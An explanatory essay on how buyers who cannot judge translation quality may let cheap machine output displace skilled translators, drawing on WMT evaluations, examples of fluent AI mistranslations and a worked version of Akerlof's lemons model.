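# How cheap AI output displaces skilled work when buyers cannot judge quality, with translation as the main case

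## What a translation buyer pays for and cannot see

Most people who pay for a translation cannot read one of the two languages, so they have trouble telling a good translation from a bad one. Economists call this an information asymmetry because the seller knows more than the buyer about the product's quality. The problem has always existed in translation, but it has become more pressing because software now produces a plausible translation of almost any text within seconds, for almost nothing, and buyers who cannot judge quality can still compare prices.

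Suppose a firm in Leeds that makes dough mixers has sold twenty to a bakery chain in Turkey. It needs its 20,000-word manual in Turkish, and nobody on its staff reads Turkish.

### From the firm to the translator

The firm sends the file to a translation agency (the trade also says "language service provider"), which quotes a price and a delivery date. The agency then picks a freelance translator, whom the firm will probably never meet, or runs the manual through translation software and perhaps pays someone to correct the result. A second linguist may or may not check the text before it goes back to Leeds. The American Translators Association's *The high cost of cheap translation* warns clients about low-bidding "envelope changers", agencies that give a translation at most a quick glance before sending it on. It adds that many agency heads are not translators themselves.

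Some clients skip the agency and hire a translator directly. Freelancers in Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* (2022) reported that about 45% of their work came from direct clients. A client can also post the job on an online marketplace and collect bids. *Cloud marketplaces* (Garcia, 2015) observes that the lowest bid there normally wins, all else being equal.

Garcia also collected the rates that online translation companies advertised in January 2014. One of them, Gengo, charged clients 5 US cents a word for its basic service and 17 cents for its premium one, and paid the basic translator 3 cents. At those rates the mixer manual would have cost $1,000 or $3,400, and the translator of the $1,000 version would have earned $600. The firm in Leeds could have compared the two prices, but it could not have told from the Turkish text what the extra $2,400 had bought. Conventional agencies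 keep a share similar to the 40% Gengo kept on its basic service. Those that answered the European Language Industry Survey, ELIS (2025), reported a gross margin of 38% on translation.

Everyone along this chain knows something the others do not. The firm knows what the manual is for and how badly a baker could be hurt by putting a hand in the wrong place. The freelancer knows both languages, how many hours the job took and whether software did most of it. Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016), in *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*, point out that the asymmetry runs both ways, since translators know more about their own skills and clients usually know more about what will happen to the text. The agency, which sits between them, has the freelancer's CV and past jobs, and can measure how much of a machine draft an editor changed. The baker in Turkey finds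 out whether the instructions work, but is not the customer and has little reason to write to Leeds unless something breaks.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted product qualities by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can check search qualities before paying and experience qualities only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, uses two standard examples, clothes for search goods and wine for experience goods. In 1973 Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase".

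A restaurant meal can have all three kinds of quality, to use an example from *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014). The diner reads the price before ordering, learns how the dish tastes by eating it, and never learns whether the vegetables were organic. Economists label a product by the kind of quality that matters most in it.

Later work on credence goods shifted the definition somewhat. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the key feature is that the customer does not know which quality he *needs*. A driver whose car runs again after a repair can see that the fault has gone, but not whether the garage replaced an engine that only needed adjusting. Translation buyers face both problems. The firm in Leeds does not know how good its Turkish manual is or how good it needs to be. Because it doesn't know what it needs, the seller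 also becomes its adviser and may be tempted to give self-serving advice.

Which category a translation falls into depends on the buyer. Suppose the firm hires a sales manager who grew up in Izmir. She can ask each bidder for a test page and compare them before ordering, so for her the translator's skill is close to a search quality. The finished manual is an experience good, because she can judge it by reading it when it arrives. But checking 20,000 words against the original takes days, so in practice she will read a few pages and trust the rest.

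A firm without such a manager, but with a new manual to translate every year, learns more slowly, through complaints from its Turkish distributor or repeated support calls about one page. Translation is therefore an experience good only in part, for errors that cause visible trouble. The firm may find out about a wrong bolt setting, but probably not about stiff phrasing that makes its mixer look like a cheap import. When a machine does break down, the firm has to guess whether the manual or the mechanic was at fault. Translators are also unsure how much clients learn this way. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, asked members of Quebec's professional association whether clients had come back to them after an unsuccessful experience with AI. The answers were mixed, and many respondents did not know.

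For a one-time buyer, translation is a credence good. Someone who has a birth certificate translated for a visa application learns only whether the office accepted it. They don't learn whether the translation contains an error that will matter in ten years, or whether one at a quarter of the price would also have been accepted.

How much a buyer can judge also depends on the direction of the translation. An importer who has a Chinese contract translated into English can judge whether the English is clear, but not whether it matches the Chinese. The firm in Leeds sells abroad and receives text in a language it cannot read, so it cannot even judge the style.

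### What is on sale

Agencies now sell three main forms of translation. In human translation, a person translates the original text, usually with software that stores earlier translations and suggests matching phrases. In post-editing, a person checks and corrects a machine's draft. Raw machine translation reaches the reader unedited. Machine translation here means any translation by software, from the older dedicated systems to the large language models that many people now use instead.

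Two services for marketing texts rank above these. Localisation adapts a text to the habits of a particular market. Transcreation rewrites a text, such as a slogan, so that it has the same effect on new readers. Palmer (2026) surveyed senior agency managers in *Beyond words* and found that both services bring in only a small share of revenue. Most revenue still comes from human translation and post-editing.

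Translators who answered the Quebec survey generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and freelancers in ELIS described the same shift, with post-editing paid at a discount. The shift is far from complete. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2025 survey of British translators in which post-editing made up 23.5% of the work on average, though it was more than half for nearly a fifth of respondents.

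A client who cannot read Turkish sees much the same thing in each case, a file of Turkish sentences with the diagrams in the right place. The term "post-editing" is especially vague, because it covers anything from a careful comparison with the original to a quick skim. Palmer describes translators who find that a badly paid job needs more time than the rate allows. They can do the extra work at a loss or let quality slip, and the client will have trouble telling which they chose.

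### How cheap output displaces skilled work

One possible explanation for the translation profession's troubles is that buyers cannot see quality, so they choose by price. Cheap machine output then wins orders that a buyer able to judge would have given to a skilled translator, and skilled translators leave the trade. Palmer makes a version of this argument. She writes that when the benefit of a more expensive service is unclear, buyers choose by price by default, and she sees a risk of "a market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which bad products drive out good ones. In her account, lower-quality post-editing is already pushing out customised translation.

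Palmer's evidence comes largely from agencies, which have an interest in selling premium services. A manager who fails to sell one may well blame the client's understanding before doubting that the service is worth the money. Palmer also found that, judging by the agencies' descriptions, localisation and transcreation generally involve the same tasks as ordinary translation, so some clients who see no difference may be right.

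A client's choice of the cheap version is only weak evidence that the client could not judge its quality. Cheap output can displace skilled work in three ways, which need different remedies.

Hidden substitution occurs when a seller passes off machine output as human work. Pym and colleagues studied a website, the Translator Scammers Directory, that documents an extreme form of it. Impostors copy the CVs and certificates of real translators, win jobs under their names and send the client raw machine translation. In a milder form, a freelancer working under their own name accepts a job at the human rate and pastes the text into a free tool. In both cases, the buyer is mistaken about what they bought, and the honest translator competes against someone with almost no costs.

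Buyers can undervalue quality even when nobody deceives them. They know that the cheap version comes from a machine but underestimate how much worse it is. Somebody in Leeds puts a page of the manual into a free tool, gets back something that looks like Turkish, and concludes that the agency is overcharging. A marketing translator in CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a set of conference slides from Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, says that AI errors are harder to detect, especially for people who do not work with languages. The agency can warn the client, but the client can easily discount a warning from someone who sells the expensive option. Agencies told Palmer that they constantly have to reassure clients that they are not against automation.

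Machine translation can also displace translators because it is good enough. The buyer has a fair idea of the difference in quality, or would not change the order on learning it, because the text does not need more. Garcia's example is the help articles that software companies publish online. For some language pairs, companies published raw machine translation, and their surveys showed that readers' satisfaction varied little between the original, the human translation and the machine version. Satisfaction is a weaker test than accuracy, since a reader can be content with a sentence that is wrong, but it is reasonable for a help article because the reader soon finds out whether the advice worked. Many other texts, such as a stranger's post on social media, would never have gone to a paid translator, so machine translation of them displaces nobody.

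We can separate the cases by imagining that the firm in Leeds had, free of charge, an employee who read Turkish perfectly and had time to check everything. If the firm would then pay for a skilled translator, its ignorance was the reason the translator lost the job and the firm went without a decent manual. If it would still buy the cheap version, its ignorance made no difference. Only hidden substitution and undervalued quality depend on what the buyer cannot see. The translator loses the order in all three cases, so a fall in translators' income is not enough to show that buyers are being fooled.

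One client can be in more than one of these positions at once. Raw output might be good enough for the mixer's cleaning schedule while the safety warnings need a professional translator, so ordering the whole manual at the lowest price is a mistake for only some of its pages.

The boundary also moves. CIOL's slides report that over the past year AI progressed much faster than its members had expected in languages including Arabic and Chinese, and that the familiar message that AI does poorly outside European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of languages. CIOL is an association of linguists and has no motive to exaggerate this. A cheap Turkish manual that was a mistake a few years ago may be a sensible purchase today, and the firm, unable to judge either version, would not know when this changed.

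### Why translation is an early case

Translators have faced competition from machines for longer than most other skilled workers. Garcia reports that around 2000, software output still needed correction, and agencies asked translators to correct it in only a few cases. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports that by 2014, 38.63% of respondents to one industry survey used machine translation in their work. Neural network systems arrived in 2016 and improved the output considerably, and generative AI followed in 2022. In the European surveys, use among translation businesses was more than 30% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, though these figures are not directly comparable with the 2014 one. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2025 survey, in which use among independent professionals had reached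 69%.

Translators faced machine competition years before most lawyers, programmers or illustrators did. Translation is also a good case for testing the theory because researchers can hire people who read both languages to judge how good a text is, then compare their answers with what ordinary buyers believe and pay.

Translation is less typical in another respect, because its buyers are less able to check the work. A client can look at a drawing, or run a program to see at least whether it starts, but the firm in Leeds cannot check its manual in any similar way. If hidden quality explains only a little of the displacement in translation, it is unlikely to explain much in trades whose clients can see more of what they are buying.

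## How well people judge translation quality

Many buyers are slightly better placed to judge a translation than the firm in Leeds, because someone in the office studied the language at school or a distributor offers to look the text over. How much this helps depends on how well that person judges translations and how much the available versions differ in quality. Researchers have measured both, but they have rarely tested the people who pay for translations.

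### Choosing with true and false labels

De Wille and Bermúdez Bausela (2018), in *Quality Perceptions and Professional Status in Translation*, asked 48 translation students and lecturers at one university in Spain to pick the best of three translations. One of the two researchers wrote a short English text on a general subject, and six people translated it into Spanish: two first-year translation students, two fourth-year students, and two lecturers with 25 and 15 years of teaching experience. For each of 12 passages, participants saw the English original and three Spanish versions, one from each level of experience.

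The unlabelled passages came first. After that, each version had a label describing its translator as a novice, a trained translator or an expert, and some of these labels were false. The table gives the share of choices that went to the lecturer's version.

| Judges | Number | No label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First- and second-year students | 11 | 27.3% | 56.8% |
| Third- and fourth-year students | 21 | 46.1% | 65.0% |
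| Lecturers | 16 | 53.2% | 87.5% |

The youngest students chose the lecturer's version 27.3% of the time, slightly less than the third expected from random choice, and gave 45.5% of their choices to the first-years' versions. Little can be concluded from this, because the percentages fit four passages per condition, so the 27.3% probably stands for 12 choices out of 44, which is about what guessing would produce. The translation lecturers clearly could see a difference, since only 12.5% of their choices went to the first-years' versions, but they still preferred a student's version almost half the time.

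Accurate labels changed the choices of every group. Support for the lecturer's version doubled among the youngest students and rose by 34 percentage points among the lecturers, which suggests that the lecturers had also been unsure and welcomed the help.

The share of all participants choosing the lecturer's version fell from 44.1% without labels to 39.1% with false ones. The lecturers and older students still chose it slightly more often than the version wrongly labeled as the expert's. The youngest students favored the mislabeled version, which received 45.5% of their choices. In a questionnaire, they were also the group least convinced that a translator's professional status determines quality.

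A seller who passes off machine output as human work is giving it a false label, and the people who knew least were the least able to see through false labels. Because buyers depend on what the seller tells them, honest certificates are valuable to them.

The experiment was small and has other weaknesses. No independent panel had rated the translations, so one counted as "better" only because someone more experienced had produced it. The lecturers judged work by colleagues from their own university, so some of their preference may reflect shared taste. The researchers had also screened the translations for a minimum standard, so nobody judged the very bad work that a buyer might receive.

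The most important limit is that all 48 participants knew both languages and had the original in front of them. De Wille and Bermúdez Bausela expect real buyers to know less and be less motivated to look closely. A buyer who reads no Spanish could only have guessed at the unlabelled passages and relied on the label for the others.

### Professional and machine translations compared

That experiment did not include a machine translation. The largest regular source of comparisons with current software is WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest. The organisers collect recent texts and commission human translations of some of them. Bilingual judges then score the human and machine versions without knowing which is which. They mark where each error occurs, grade it as minor or major, and give the passage a score out of 100.

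*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 15 language pairs in the 2025 contest, most of them from English into languages such as Czech, Japanese, Icelandic and Maasai. For each pair, professional annotators scored around 9,000 words in each of four or five kinds of text. The human translation finished in the winning group, meaning the top entries that the scores could not separate, for only six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in 14. The organisers chose hard documents for three of the text types, so easy texts cannot explain the result.

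Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the 2026 scores from the raw data, which came from 383 annotators and 48 entries. Translation done from scratch by a person ranked first whether every passage or every document counted equally. Post-edited translation ranked eighth by one of these measures and second by the other.

The lead was narrow, though. The from-scratch versions averaged 83.7 on the passages Kanojia and colleagues compared, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 82 and 83 on a different set. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different languages. The organisers had human translations for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis.

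The team could make a stricter comparison with its own contest entry, for which seven models translated every document and software chose one version of each. The software often chose poorly, so the entry fairly represents decent machine translation but not the best available. On identical passages, the entry scored as follows against the human versions.

| Human version | Type of text | Passages | Machine entry | Human |
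|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Speech | 267 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| From scratch | Everything else | 1,096 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Post-edited | Speech | 309 | 63.9 | 83.4 |
| Post-edited | Everything else | 1,161 | 77.5 | 79.7 |

Outside speech, the gap is two to four points. The team found no reliable difference between the machine entry and from-scratch translation on software text, or between the machine entry and post-editing on news. The machine entry failed badly more often, with 15.0% of its passages scoring below 50, compared with 10.8% of post-edited passages. Paying a person to check the draft therefore did not rule out bad passages.

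Several things changed between the two contests, and any of them may have helped the human translators. WMT (2026) announced a new brief for its translators and encouraged them to post-edit. It also attached instructions to each text, such as a glossary or a required level of formality, and counted failures to follow them as errors. Judges worked from screenshots of social media posts and from the original video of speech, while most software translated speech from an automatic transcript full of mistakes. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere, calls an older test of the same kind mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 texts. So a claim that machines match professionals may be true only for some sets of texts.

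Scores from human judges are also less reliable than their decimal points suggest. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human evaluators differ in skill, training and leniency, and that their agreement was low and varied with the language pair, type of text and marking scheme. Averaging over hundreds of judges evens out much of this variation, but a client who pays one reviewer for a second opinion doesn't get that benefit.

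### Literary texts

Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts were the easiest for the 2025 systems to translate, though one would expect human translators to have their greatest advantage there. The literary sample was the first two chapters of an amateur English story from a fan fiction site, about 9,900 words, and two Japanese short stories from 1938 and 1942 for translation into Chinese. The organisers filtered news, speech and social media texts for difficulty but had too little literary material to do the same, which probably explains part of the result.

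The method also suits fiction poorly. Judges scored passages of about a hundred words, with the surrounding text available, and marked errors, but much in a novel depends on choices that are not errors. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) reproduces an example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn, the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?", which means "Are you tired?" The French shows that the person addressed is male. In the book Hahn was translating, it also marks the moment when two characters stop addressing each other formally. "Are you tired?" conveys neither, yet a judge looking for errors might find nothing to mark.

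In an essay quoted by languagehat, former translation proofreader Victoria Livingstone describes translating a public notice into Spanish with a colleague. The notice asked viewers to imagine water pollution as rubber duckies, which are iconic in the United States. Her colleague, who came from Mexico City, found them a bizarre central image for a Spanish notice, and as Livingstone remembers it, they wrote "toys" instead. When she gave the line to ChatGPT in 2025, it produced a grammatical sentence about rubber ducks. A buyer who read Spanish as a second language would probably have approved it.

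The contest result is good evidence that machines no longer make many outright errors in fiction, but much weaker evidence about whether readers would enjoy a whole machine-translated novel as much as a human translation.

### Why fluent errors get through

A translation can read badly or change the meaning of the original. Anyone who reads the target language notices bad writing, but finding a change in meaning usually requires comparing the two texts. People tend to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. This worked fairly well with older software, because a system that garbled the meaning usually garbled the grammar too.

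Livingstone remembers a document about "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. Google Translate had rendered the phrase as "asma de la cadera", or asthma of the hip. Any Spanish speaker could tell something was wrong without seeing the English. When she later tried the phrase in ChatGPT, the translation was correct.

Newer errors are harder to notice. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on BBC interviews, describes one in a French legal document that an AI system translated into English and the translator Ariella Baltié then checked. The original named a woman as "Madame X, épouse Y", which means "Mrs X, wife of Y". But "épouse" is also a form of the French verb "to marry", and the system translated it as the verb, so the English had Mrs X marrying Y.

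The English sentence is grammatical, names the right two people, and states the sort of fact that legal documents contain. A lawyer who reads only English has no reason to suspect a mistake, and may wonder only about the date of the wedding. If the case depends on whether a couple acquired property before or after they married, the mistake could matter a great deal.

The same document translated "le demandeur" (the claimant) as "the requester". An English lawyer might well catch this error without knowing French, because nobody calls a party to a lawsuit a requester. Subject knowledge can therefore make up for some missing language knowledge, but only where the error also breaks a convention of the field.

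Carol Bereuter, a medical translator in the same article, saw an AI text in which the Greek letter μ, for micro, had become milli. A dose of 50 micrograms would become 50 milligrams, a thousand times too much. A pharmacist who knew the drug would notice. A careful person who knew no foreign languages could also catch this error by comparing the numbers and units in the two files. The firm in Leeds could check its bolt settings the same way.

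Bereuter thinks better AI has made the problem worse, because everything now sounds natural and mistakes are harder to find. She earns her living from careful translation, but her reasoning is sound. Improvements remove the ridiculous errors along with many others, and the remaining errors appear in good prose, so buyers can no longer rely on bad style as a warning. Because there are fewer errors, though, buyers may still be safer overall.

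Software that scores translations can make the same mistake. Kanojia and colleagues' selection method picked fluent Russian over correct Kazakh for 51 of 198 Kazakh documents before they corrected it. Another automatic judge, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), ranked post-edited texts first and placed translation from scratch, which the human judges liked best, in the middle.

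### How errors come to light

Suppose the sales manager from Izmir checks 1,000 of the manual's 20,000 words against the English. If one instruction in the manual is wrong, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If five are wrong, scattered at random, her chance of finding at least one is about 23%. She can learn a good deal about the style from her sample, because it is much the same on every page, but very little about rare mistakes.

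Finding translation errors reliably means reading the whole text. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles, did this in a study of 119 articles in ten language pairs, which took 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. Colliander reports that its translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the errors altered the meaning. The association's founder, John Zimmerman, concluded that such texts cannot be published unchecked.

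Checking did not catch everything either. Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's paid translators in 2026 after finding invented material in published articles, including false source references. Zimmerman replied that editors had flagged well under one percent of the articles. That is reassuring only about the errors people noticed, and false references are among the easiest to notice because anyone can look them up without knowing the original language.

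Outside Wikipedia, people usually find translation errors because they have a reason to look. In a lawsuit, the other side may have its own translator read the contract. An asylum seeker whose claim fails over a mistranslated statement has every reason to contest it, but can do so only if someone tells them what the translation says. Someone at the pharmacy may notice a wrong dose in a translated leaflet. If no one does and the patient falls ill, the doctors will look for a medical cause before anyone suspects the leaflet.

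Complaints from readers like the baker in Turkey seldom reach the buyer, and a reader given an instruction that makes sense but is wrong has no reason to complain until it causes a problem. Many errors are also in pages that nobody acts on, so they do no harm and the buyer goes on thinking the supplier is reliable.

This skews what people know about translation errors. Baltié found the mistakes in the legal document while reviewing it, and Livingstone's job was quality control, so their examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often such errors go unnoticed. A supplier's record of few complaints does not show that either.

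### Which buyers are uninformed, and about which texts

The Spanish students' results suggest that knowing a language is not always enough to judge a translation. After two years or less of a translation degree, they were no better than chance at picking out the lecturers' work, at least when all the versions were acceptable. A manager with school Spanish is unlikely to do better. Such a manager can spot a clumsy text but may assume a fluent one is accurate, and is arguably more likely to be misled than a colleague who knows no Spanish and asks for help.

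For many texts, being unable to judge a translation now does little harm. In the 2026 machine entry, only 5.5% of the software passages and 7.7% of the news passages scored below 50. Zimmerman, who insists on checking encyclopaedia articles, told the BBC that unedited machine output is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists.

The entry did far worse on social media posts, where 20.2% of passages scored below 50, and on speech, where 29.7% did. Stronger systems also scored lower on this kind of material. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshots. The choice of supplier therefore still matters a good deal for subtitles, but a viewer who doesn't know the original language will rarely notice a wrong line.

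The contests included no contracts, medical leaflets or machine manuals, so they don't show how well people judge translations of those texts. The only evidence consists of individual errors that professionals happened to catch. These are also the texts in which one wrong word can do the most damage, so buyers who cannot judge quality face the greatest risk with little research to rely on.

Buyers also know little about which machine they are getting. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task in the 2025 contest. In the 2026 data, translations that Kanojia and colleagues' software chose from the smaller, freely available models scored 14 to 17 points below those from the six strongest systems on the same passages. That is several times the gap between the machine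 entry and the human translators on ordinary written text. A client who has agreed to machine translation and would be satisfied with the best of it cannot tell from the Turkish which kind of system the agency used.

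## How hidden quality drives out skilled sellers

A client who cannot tell which of two translations is better has no reason to pay more for either one. Akerlof (1970) showed that this can be enough to push the better sellers out of a market. His paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad).

### Akerlof's used cars

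Suppose the quality of used cars ranges from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. An owner values a car at its quality, so the owner of a car of quality 1.2 will sell it for anything above 1.2. Buyers value every car at one and a half times its quality, so the same car is worth 1.8 to them. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. The average car has quality 1, so the average gain from a sale would be 0.5.

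Now suppose only the owners know the quality. Every car has the same price, p, and owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The quality of those cars is spread evenly from 0 to p, so it averages p/2. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, less than the price. Above a price of 2, all the cars are on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nobody buys a car at any price.

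At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell, and the average car is worth $1,500 to a buyer. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. At $1,125, more owners withdraw, and the price and the average value keep falling in the same way. Economists call this withdrawal of the better sellers adverse selection.

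The complete collapse depends on Akerlof's numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice their quality, all the cars would sell. They would also all sell if quality ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, because at a price of 2 the average car would be worth 2.25 to a buyer. A market disappears only when it contains enough very bad goods and buyers don't value the good ones much more than their owners do. Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture and did not claim that his example was realistic.

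### A leaflet in Turkish

Suppose the firm in Leeds needs a warranty leaflet in Turkish. The work costs the translator £80, including what she could earn elsewhere, and a good translation is worth £140 to the firm. A machine version costs £5 to produce and is worth £50. These figures are invented, but their order matches a more general model of AI output in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026), where skilled work is worth more than it costs and machine work is worth less than skilled work costs.

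The translator's version creates £60 of value (140 − 80) and the machine version £45 (50 − 5), so a firm that could judge the quality of both would hire the translator.

The firm can't judge the quality of the leaflets. If a share q of those on offer is human work, the average leaflet is worth 140q + 50(1 − q), or 50 + 90q, pounds, and the firm will pay no more than that. The translator needs at least £80, so she stays only if 50 + 90q is at least 80, which requires q to be at least one third. When half the leaflets are human work, the firm will pay up to £95. When a quarter are, it will pay up to £72.50, and she turns the job down.

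She may leave the trade even if the share is above one third, because 50 + 90q is only the most the firm would pay. The price will be lower if sellers undercut each other.

After the translators leave, the market survives, unlike Akerlof's, because a machine leaflet is worth more than it costs. The firm buys one, and the sale creates £45 of value instead of £60, a loss of £15 per job, or a quarter of what the trade could have produced. By then the firm knows to expect a machine version and pays accordingly. It would happily pay £100 for a real translator, but it cannot tell one from a machine seller, who would also take the £100. Akerlof counts the honest sales that never happen as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

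Translators' costs vary. Cao points out that those with the highest costs leave first and that each departure lowers the price for the rest. Suppose ten translators have costs of £62, £66, £70 and so on up to £98, and each offers to translate one leaflet. At first they compete with ten machine-translated leaflets, and later with twenty.

| Machine leaflets | Translators | Most a buyer will pay | Translators who then leave |
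|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | £95.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | £92.63 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | £90.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | £75.71 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | £65.00 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | £54.29 | 1 |

The market settles at eight working translators when there are ten machine leaflets, and at none when there are twenty. A trade can therefore look stable for years as machine output grows, then shrink quickly. If the better translators also charge more, the best ones leave first.

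### Unlimited supply

In the simplest version of Akerlof's used-car model, q is the share of cars made that are good, and the owner of a lemon can sell it only once. Someone selling machine translation can bid for every job on an online marketplace in the same morning, which lowers q, here the share of offers that come from skilled translators. If translators need q to be at least one third to stay in the market, 100 of them can stay alongside 200 machine offers but not 201.

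Those extra offers cost almost nothing because, as *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) explains, a generative model is expensive to develop but each further piece of output is very cheap. Music gives some idea of the possible scale. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites figures from the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos showing that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than a third of daily uploads to one large streaming service, and that 97% of listeners in a blind test could not tell AI music from human music. These tracks may be a much smaller share of what people play, though, and a listener who enjoys a song has less to lose from not knowing who made it than a firm has from a bad leaflet.

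Translators can also start selling machine output. At a price of £95, a translator who does the work earns £15 above her costs, while one who pastes the text into a free tool earns £90. Switching to the tool gains her the same £75 at any price, as long as the client can't tell. The owner of a good car has no comparable way to save money by turning it into a lemon. The share of human work could therefore fall even if no new sellers arrived, and only honesty, professional pride and the risk of exposure would prevent it.

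In Cao's model, the market does not recover once skilled producers have left. Clients would offer a returning translator only about £50. Cao adds that in practice, subsidies, licensing, reputation or love of the work may keep some skilled people working.

### Beliefs, repeat business and guarantees

Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer, but the firm in Leeds can only guess how many translators use machines. Suppose 60% of the leaflets are human work but the firm, having read a lot about AI, believes that only 25% are. It will offer no more than £72.50, the translators will leave, and its belief that most leaflets are machine-made will come true. Too much trust has the opposite effect. If the firm believes that half the leaflets are human work when only a tenth are, it will pay up to £95 for a leaflet worth £59 on average, and the translators will stay in business.

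In Akerlof's model, buyers and sellers also deal with each other only once, without reputations or guarantees. Experiments have relaxed these assumptions. In *Experimental Studies of Markets with Buyers Ignorant of Quality Before Purchase* (Lynch, Miller and colleagues, 1986), students played buyers and sellers for real money. Sellers could supply a "Regular" or a "Super", and buyers knew that a Super was worth more to them and cost the seller more, usually by a dollar. When sellers could not develop a reputation for poor quality, they sold only Regulars. The wish to win repeat customers was not enough to make them supply Supers, but a rule requiring truthful labels was.

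Dunkle, Isaac and Solimine (2022), in *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets*, repeated the test in an updated laboratory market and found strong support for the original results. Sellers could make non-binding claims about quality, and buyers could recognise each seller from one sale to the next, but this recognition was not enough on its own to make the market efficient.

Outcomes in translation may be worse than in these experiments, because buyers in the original markets learned the grade soon after paying. The firm in Leeds may never learn what it bought, so its repeat orders put even less pressure on the seller. But a laboratory session lasts a few hours, while a firm may use the same agency for ten years. Over that time a few errors will probably come to light, and the agency would risk losing a large account.

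Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the things that counteract the problem. A guarantee works if it costs bad sellers more than good ones. Suppose a translator charges £90 for the leaflet and promises a fixed payment if it causes a provable problem, as 20% of machine leaflets and 2% of human ones do. A machine seller makes £85 at that price before any payout, so the payment must be at least £425 to deter him from making the same promise. The translator then pays out an average of £8.50 per job and still makes £1.50.

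But if only a tenth of the problems are ever discovered, the guaranteed payment has to be £4,250 on a £90 job. Few freelancers could afford to promise that, and a client might not believe one who did. Guarantees are therefore least practical for work with hidden faults, where buyers need them most. A large agency with insurance could more easily offer one.

### Buyers who know it is a machine

Now suppose the agency is honest. It offers the firm a human leaflet for £80 or a machine leaflet for £5 and says which is which. The human version is worth £90 more to the firm and costs £75 more, so the firm should choose it. But the firm believes it is worth only £40 more, so it buys the machine leaflet and loses £15 of value without realising it.

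This is undervalued quality. The loss is still £15, but it comes from a mistaken comparison rather than from adverse selection. The translator can still say who she is and charge her own price, so a nearby bakery supplier that understands the difference can hire her for £80, however many machine sellers there are. If a third of buyers judge correctly, about a third of the orders go to translators. One buyer's mistake does not lower the price other buyers will pay, so there is no tipping point like the one in the table.

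A firm that misjudges how much more a human translation is worth loses out only if the mistake changes its choice. When the translator costs £75 more than the machine, a firm that wrongly puts the difference in value at £80 still hires the translator. Mistakes that do change the choice matter most for important texts. If a human translation of the mixer's safety warnings were worth £1,000 more than the machine's and still cost only £75 more, a firm that put the difference at £40 would use the machine and lose £925.

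Buyers can also overrate human work. Someone whose opinion of machine translation dates from 2010 might think the leaflets differ by £90 when improvements have cut the difference to £60, and would then waste £15 by hiring a translator. So buyers' mistakes reduce the demand for translators only if more buyers underrate human work than overrate it. Modern machine errors read fluently, which suggests that more do underrate it, but machine translation has improved so quickly that some buyers probably still overrate the difference.

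Hidden substitution and undervalued quality call for different remedies. Truthful labels worked in the laboratory because the students already knew what each grade was worth to them. A label does not help a firm that knows it is buying a machine-translated leaflet but misjudges the consequences. That firm needs evidence of the difference in quality, such as an independent Turkish reader's comparison of two sample pages. The comparison would not help a firm facing hidden substitution, because even if the firm knew what a translator's work was worth, it still could not tell which seller was providing it.

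The two problems are worse together. If the firm cannot tell the leaflets apart and also thinks a human one is worth only £40 more, it will pay at most £(50 + 40q). Translators then need q to be at least three quarters, instead of one third.

### When the machine is the better buy

If the software improves until a machine leaflet is worth £70 and still costs £5, it creates £65 of net value, £5 more than the translator's version. Even a firm that read perfect Turkish would then choose the machine, so labels or better information would not win the order back for the translator. In general, displacement is efficient when the difference in value is smaller than the difference in cost. Here, that happens once the machine leaflet is worth more than £65.

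Better machines also ease the lemons problem for translators, just as their work stops being the better buy. If the firm cannot tell the leaflets apart, it will now pay up to 70 + 70q, so translators can stay in the market among disguised machine sellers as long as q is at least one seventh. Cao, however, argues that better AI output increases the pressure on skilled producers, because it is harder to distinguish from their work and buyers give up trying. Both effects could happen at once, so the number of translators still working doesn't show whether buyers are choosing well.

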